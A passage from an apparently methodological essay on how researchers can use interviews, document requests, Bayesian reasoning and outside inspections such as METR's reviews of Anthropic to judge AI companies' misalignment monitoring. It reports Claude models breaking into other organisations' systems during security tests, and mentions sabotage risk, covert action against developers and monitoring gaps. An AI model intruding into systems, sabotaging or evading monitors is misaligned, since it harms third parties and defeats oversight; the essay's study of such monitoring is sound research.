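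Two people could agree on every fact about Anthropic and still disagree about whether "neither company is acting responsibly." In the passages the two reporters quote, Coxon does not describe a particular test that someone skipped or a warning that someone ignored. His resignation is good evidence that at least one informed insider was alarmed enough to leave, and the replies show that some who stayed shared his fears. The resignation is much weaker evidence of how either company tests or monitors its models.

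### Admissions and reassurances

People usually give more weight to an admission than to a reassurance, with good reason. An engineer at a careful firm will say that it tests its models thoroughly, but an engineer at a careless firm may say the same to protect the firm or their job, so the answer does little to show which kind of firm it is. An admission such as "We released it before the tests had finished" is stronger evidence, because few engineers would say this if it weren't true. The more often people would make such an admission falsely, the less extra weight it deserves.

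There are several situations in which an admission deserves less weight:

- It costs the speaker nothing. An engineer who complains that another department ignores its alerts is making that department look bad.
- It serves another interest. A safety manager who says the team is too small to test properly may be hoping for a bigger budget, and a company that says its models are dangerously capable may also be impressing investors.
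- The listener wants to hear it. Among people who worry about AI, admitting to worry can be the socially desirable answer.
- It draws attention away from something worse. A manager may readily admit to poor record-keeping if this keeps the interviewer from asking about a failed test.
- The speaker doesn't know what other teams are doing.

A reassuring answer can also be strong evidence if it is specific and many employees would know if it were false, as with OpenAI's description of its internal monitor. Such an answer can be more credible than a vague admission that the firm "could do more".

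The Lund interviewees said that dedicated testing was scarce, which looks like an admission, and they had no obvious reason to invent it. But they may not have found it embarrassing to say, because few of their competitors seem to do this kind of testing either. Interviewees who knew about the lead author's doctoral project may also have guessed that the researchers hoped to find a gap. None of this suggests that they were insincere, and they may not have counted checks that their firms call something else.

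## How to design interviews and combine them with other evidence

An engineer who says that the firm investigates every alert may be right, may be mistaken, or may be speaking out of loyalty to the firm. Asking the same engineer more questions often won't settle which. A researcher can also ask someone in another department, read the alert log, or find out whether an outsider has inspected the system. Social scientists call this triangulation, which means checking a claim against kinds of evidence that are likely to go wrong in different ways.

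The number of sources matters less than whether they could share the same error. Suppose a robot maker's communications office issues a press release about the firm's monitoring and also briefs an engineer, who repeats the information to an interviewer. If the office has misunderstood the monitoring, both statements are wrong, so together they are barely better evidence than one alone. The monitoring software's alert log may record only some kinds of error, but the office's misunderstanding doesn't affect it.

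In *Spies as Informants*, Davies (2001) set out the rules he had used to combine sources when studying how MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was organised. Officials had tried to remove traces of intelligence work from the public archives, so he interviewed 13 former officers and compared their accounts with memoirs and surviving documents. A researcher studying a frontier developer has similar problems, because few people know the facts and most records are secret.

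Davies gave an account more weight if the speaker had first-hand knowledge, if their job put them in a good position to know, and if the rest of what they said agreed with other sources. Where he had only interviews, he wanted at least two independent ones before relying on a claim. When interviews conflicted with each other or with memoirs, he left out the disputed point if it was minor. If it was too important to omit, he followed a clear majority and mentioned the doubt in a source note, or told readers that the accounts disagreed. When interviews conflicted with written records, he usually went with the records.

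Davies justifies the two-interview rule by comparing it to sending a message down two noisy channels. Each channel adds its own noise, so whatever comes out of both is probably the message. This works only if the noise in one channel is independent of the noise in the other. Davies relied on snowball recruitment, and retired officers of one service may have been telling each other the same stories for decades. Accounts from two engineers who attended the same safety briefing have the same problem. Asking "How do you know?" helps because it can reveal that both are repeating what one manager told them.

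Davies's preference for written records also needs some adjustment for AI companies. He was comparing memories with papers that officials had mostly written for each other, and he acknowledges that even these can be incomplete or self-serving. Committee minutes, for instance, tend to record what everyone could agree on and leave out the argument. A company writes its published policies for outsiders, so researchers should trust them less. If an engineer remembers ten alerts last month and the alert log lists 40, the researcher should believe the log. But the engineer is probably a better source than a published policy of investigating every alert if he says nobody has time to do it.

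### What another interview is worth

Some invented numbers make it easier to compare different kinds of evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a firm monitors its AI for misalignment. An employee of a firm that does would say "yes" 95% of the time when asked. An employee of a firm that doesn't would still say "yes" 50% of the time, perhaps because they count a dashboard of server errors. After one "yes", the probability that the firm really does monitor for misalignment is

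(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 66%.

Working with odds is quicker. Even odds are 1 to 1, and each piece of evidence multiplies them by the chance of seeing it if the firm monitors, divided by the chance of seeing it if the firm doesn't. A "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If 60% of firms that monitor would show the researcher a dated record of an alert about unintended behaviour, and 5% of the others would produce something that looked like one, such a record multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.05 = 12.

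| What the researcher learns | Calculation of the odds | Probability that the firm monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 50% |
| One "yes" | 1.9 | 66% |
| Two independent "yes" answers | 1.9 × 1.9 | 78% |
| One "yes" and a dated alert record | 1.9 × 12 | 96% |
| One "yes", but no record when asked for one | 1.9 × (0.4/0.95) | 44% |
| A "no" at the outset | 0.05/0.5 | 9% |

The second "yes" adds 12 percentage points only because the example assumes that the two answers are independent. If a press officer told both employees what to say, the second would say "yes" whether or not the firm monitored anything, and the probability would stay at 66%.

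Asking a better question can also help more than adding another interview. If asking about the last alert cut the share of false "yes" answers from 50% to 20%, one "yes" would raise the probability to 83%, which is higher than two "yes" answers to the vague question would raise it.

The "no" is very informative only if employees of firms with monitoring nearly always know about it. If 40% of them would say "no" because another department does the monitoring, the probability that the firm has monitoring after a "no" is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%, and the researcher would have learned almost nothing.

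The result also depends on how common monitoring is to begin with. If only one firm in ten monitors for misalignment, a "yes" raises the probability from 10% to just 17%, and adding the alert record brings it to 72%. Nobody knows the real values of any of these numbers, so a researcher who published "96%" would be claiming false precision. The calculation is useful for deciding what to ask for next, and doing it requires the researcher to consider how often a firm without monitoring would give the same answer.

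### Tracing a decision

To learn why a firm did something, a researcher can use process tracing, which means testing an explanation step by step within a single case. Take the engineer who said that a manager dropped a test for reward hacking because it delayed every update by two days. If that is true, several other things should be true as well:

1. The release records show updates going out about two days later after the test began.
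2. Somebody complained about the delay, and the manager heard about it.
3. The manager removed the test after the complaint, not before.
4. Updates became faster again once the test had gone.

The researcher should also work out what rival explanations predict. If the manager dropped the test because the only person who could run it had left, the departure should predate the decision. If the reason was too many false alarms, engineers should remember arguing about them.

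Some evidence is much better at ruling an explanation out than at confirming it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of check a hoop test, because an explanation must get through the hoop to survive. If the company removed the test a month before anyone complained, the engineer's explanation is almost certainly wrong, but if the dates are in the right order, several explanations remain possible. Van Evera called evidence that strongly confirms an explanation a smoking gun. An example would be an email in which the manager wrote "we can't keep losing two days, take it out". The absence of such an email would prove little, because managers make many such decisions in conversation.

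Oisín Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, explains what this means for choosing interviewees. Researchers use elite interviews to confirm what other sources have established, to learn what a group thinks, to draw conclusions about a larger population, or to reconstruct an event. Drawing conclusions about a population calls for random sampling, but Tansey argues that random sampling is a mistake when reconstructing an event because it could leave out the people who mattered most. Only a few people may have taken part in the decision to drop the test, and the researcher should try to interview all of them, including the manager, rather than a random sample of their colleagues.

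If the manager refuses, the researcher can still check the dates and ask whoever received the manager's instructions. But the researcher will be less certain of the reason for the decision than of its timing, and should say so.

### Blind scoring in the World Management Survey

Process tracing describes one firm in detail. Comparing many firms requires interviews with comparable answers, and economists have a well-tested design for this. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) reported on interviews at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The project grew into the World Management Survey.

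Interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked about 18 practices, such as how the plant tracked its performance and what happened to people who did badly. They asked open questions, such as "Tell me how you monitor your production process", and then asked for details and examples, instead of asking whether the plant monitored production every day. The interviewer, not the manager, then scored each practice from 1 to 5 using a grid that described poor, middling and good practice.

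The managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, so they had less reason to try for a high score. The interviewers didn't know how well the firm was doing financially, so they couldn't score it more generously because it was known to be successful.

To test the scores, the team interviewed 64 of the firms again, with a different interviewer and a different manager. The two overall scores had a correlation of about 0.73, far higher than the 0.16 that Gerhart and colleagues found for personnel managers at the same firm. The comparison somewhat favors the survey, because averaging 18 practices cancels out many errors, whereas the personnel figure concerned one practice at a time.

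Firms with higher scores also tended to be more productive and more profitable, which partly meets Jerolmack and Khan's demand for proof that what people say predicts what they do. But managers at successful firms might just be better talkers, and keeping interviewers unaware of the firm's results would not prevent that.

A study of misalignment could borrow most of this design. An interviewer could ask, "How do you find out when the system has done something nobody intended?" and score the answer. A firm might score 1 if it waits for customers to complain, and 3 if software flags odd behaviour but nobody has to respond. A 5 would require staff to investigate flagged cases within a set time and be able to describe a recent one.

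It is easy to keep interviewers uninformed about a pump manufacturer but almost impossible to do so with OpenAI. The team could instead remove names from the transcripts and have a second person score them, although a description of a frontier developer's work will often identify the company. Some ethics committees may object to hiding the scoring from interviewees. Researchers could tell interviewees about the scoring afterwards and let them withdraw their answers, but the firms with the worst scores may be the ones that withdraw.

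A bigger problem is that economists could compare their scores with profits and productivity, but nobody has an equally good measure of harm from misalignment. A high score would show that a firm can describe careful monitoring in convincing detail, but not whether the monitoring catches anything.

### Inspectors with access

Someone with access to a company's own evidence can go further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its models. The most relevant review covers Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). In that report, Anthropic made a chain of claims about misalignment, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. An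 appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained non-public material, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made some small changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions.

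Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is low-risk even at a company with poor safeguards. Outside experts' agreement with Anthropic that the risk is low is therefore weak evidence about whether a practice reduces risk, though people who read an accurate newspaper report of it would probably conclude that the safeguards work. The agreement also may not last as models become more capable.

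The internal report also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The difference ran the other way for Z.ai, whose public documents made it look less careful than its survey answers did. Readers can't correct for withheld material unless they know whether it makes a company look better or worse. The reviewers could tell them that even though the examples stayed private.

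This review is only partly independent of Anthropic. The reviewers judged the argument themselves but took their facts from Anthropic's report, so they could not have found an incident that Anthropic's staff had overlooked.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar case from a few weeks before. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found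 no others as serious.

Any Anthropic employee interviewed at the start of August could have said in good faith that there had been three such incidents. That count was wrong, and the error came to light because someone had to gather records for an outsider. A request for documents can therefore be useful even before the researcher reads them, because someone at the firm has to check its records.

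Other METR reviews drew on more kinds of evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) combined internal documents with written answers and interviews with key employees. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, it saw five passages that Anthropic had kept from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

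In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The update adds that evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess.

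The deeper access changed what METR concluded about a different risk, that AI could speed up AI research dangerously. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was also plausible. The public statement wasn't false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

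### What inspectors may publish

The public often can't see the evidence that persuaded outside evaluators. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's interpretation, much as an interviewer relies on a well-placed informant, although METR doesn't work for Anthropic and publishes under its own name.

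OpenAI has also agreed to outside assessments, with particular restrictions on the use of interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions for Apollo Research, which is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

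This strict form of triangulation would keep one employee's misunderstanding out of a published report, but it also gives the company influence over the remarks most likely to embarrass it. If an engineer says that colleagues ignore alerts, and the logs can't show whether anyone read them, Apollo may have to leave the remark out. The right to report a refusal is valuable for that reason, and interviewers who let a company check its quotations should ask for the same right.

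METR reported in October 2026 that outsiders given access to OpenAI had found gaps in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's earlier survey answer, because a monitor can run on all standard deployments and still miss things.

Inspection works best on claims that are precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An inspector can establish that an engineer opened an alert on 3 March and closed it four minutes later, but whether the monitoring is good enough is still partly a matter of opinion, however much access the inspector has.

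### How findings age

A finding about an AI company can become outdated before it is published. A study can take more than a year to get from the first interview to a journal, and in that time a frontier developer may release several models and rewrite its safety framework. Researchers should report when they collected their evidence as well as when they published it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, so a reader in December can tell that the findings are nine months old.

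New facts about the past can also change how a finding looks. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The fourth incident that Anthropic discovered in August took place in January and involved an early version of the same model. It happened during a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but nobody at METR or Anthropic knew about it in March. METR had suspected that there might be more undetected misbehaviour because it had noticed some minor cases that Anthropic's alignment assessment missed.

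When interview findings become dated, researchers can go back to the same people, as Vaast did in 2020 and 2023. Davies had other reasons to return to his interviewees. He noticed ambiguities after typing up an interview, and later interviews often raised something new that he wanted to ask earlier interviewees about.

Three years is a long gap between interviews at a frontier developer. If 15% of interviewees changed jobs each year, only about 12 of 20 would still be in the same post by then (20 × 0.85³ ≈ 12.3). For the others, the researcher must choose between the original interviewee, who can say how their views have changed, and the successor, who can describe what the firm does now. The successor is usually the better choice for a study of company practice, though a short call with the original interviewee may explain why things changed.

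In a second interview, it is best to ask about current practice before mentioning the earlier answers, because people may otherwise try to be consistent with them. The researcher can then read out the old answer and ask what happened in between. Asking only "What has changed since last time?" would depend on the kind of recollection that Golden found unreliable in chief executives.

### A plan for 25 interviews

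A small team could put most of this into practice with 25 interviews. The research question should be narrow, such as how makers of industrial robots find out that an AI system has done something nobody intended, and what they do next. "How does industry manage misalignment?" is too broad for a study of this size.

The team starts with a list of all the robot makers in a region, separates large firms from small ones, and approaches firms in random order within each group until ten agree in total. At each firm it interviews one person who handles alerts and one who can delay a release, which makes 20 interviews. It should try to contact the two separately, so that a manager doesn't choose both. Colleagues tend to give similar answers, so it is better to spread the interviews across ten firms than across four. Interviewing people in two roles also provides some check on each firm's first account.

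The team holds back the other five interviews for people who might prove it wrong. After about 12 interviews, the researchers write down their best explanation so far and what would count against it. If they think, for instance, that firms monitor for unintended behaviour only after an accident, they look for a firm that monitors but has had no accident, and for one that had an accident and changed nothing. If two people at the same firm contradict each other, a third interview there may be a better use of one of the five. The team should do all five even if it has already reached saturation.

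Most of each interview should be about one event:

1. Has the system ever done something that you or its users did not intend? When was the last time?
2. How did you find out?
3. What did you do next, and whom did you tell?
4. What changed afterwards? Did you consider anything that you decided against?
5. Which parts of this did you see yourself?
6. Is there a record of it that I could look at?
7. Who here would describe it differently?

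An interviewee who has never seen a misalignment incident can describe the last false alarm, or the checks done before the most recent update. The interviewer should avoid the word "misalignment" until the end, then ask what the interviewee takes it to mean. Two people should code each transcript without knowing what the firm has published about its safety work.

The team asks every firm for the same three documents: a dated record of one alert, the checklist for the latest release, and the written policy on incidents. It can offer to view the alert record on a shared screen, with customers' names hidden, and to take no copy. Many firms will still refuse. The team should then note whether the firm said the record exists but is confidential, said it doesn't exist, or didn't answer. A refusal on legal advice is much weaker evidence of poor monitoring than an admission that nobody keeps records.

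Even a small interview study takes a lot of time. If each interview takes an hour to prepare, an hour to conduct, two hours to correct the transcript and four hours for each of two people to code, 25 interviews take 300 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. That excludes recruitment, which may take longer than the interviews, and any negotiations with company lawyers. A second round with the original 20 posts a year later would add 240 hours. A team without time for this could return only to the firms that have since released a major new product or had an incident, as long as it makes clear that these firms are not typical.

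Refusals limit what the study can show about the industry. Suppose the team has to approach 30 firms to get ten to take part, and six of the ten produce a convincing alert record. Anywhere from none to all of the 20 firms that refused might have such a record, so the share among all 30 could be anything from 20% to 87%. Drawing firms at random from a list lets the team state this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

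Readers need to see who refused. Erik Bleich and Robert Pekkanen (2013), in *How to Report Interview Data*, recommend an appendix that lists everyone the researchers approached, including people who declined or never replied. It shows how the researchers found each person, the format and length of the interview, how they recorded it, and whether they reached saturation for that kind of interviewee. For a study like this one, it makes sense to add a column for documents. A few invented entries might look like this:

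| Person | How found | Outcome | Length and recording | Alert record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, handles alerts, small firm | Random draw from list | Interviewed in March | 55 minutes, audio | Shown on screen |
| 1B, approves releases, same firm | Approached separately | Interviewed in March | 40 minutes, notes only | Confirmed the date from memory |
| 2A, handles alerts, large firm | Random draw from list | Declined on legal advice | None | Not requested |
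| 3A, handles alerts, small firm | Random draw from list | No reply to three emails | None | Not requested |
| 4A, head of safety, large firm | Suggested by 1B as likely to disagree | Interviewed in May | 60 minutes, audio, two quotations withdrawn | Exists, but withheld |

Codes such as "1A" work like the serial numbers that Davies gave his informants. Readers can tell which statements come from the same person or firm without learning who it is. In a small industry, though, several details that are harmless on their own can together identify someone. If only one large robot maker in the region has a head of safety, the last row identifies that person to every competitor. The team may have to replace job titles with broader categories, or leave the code off the most sensitive quotations, which makes the findings harder to check. The team should decide this before the first interview, because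 it can't promise people more anonymity than the published table will give them.
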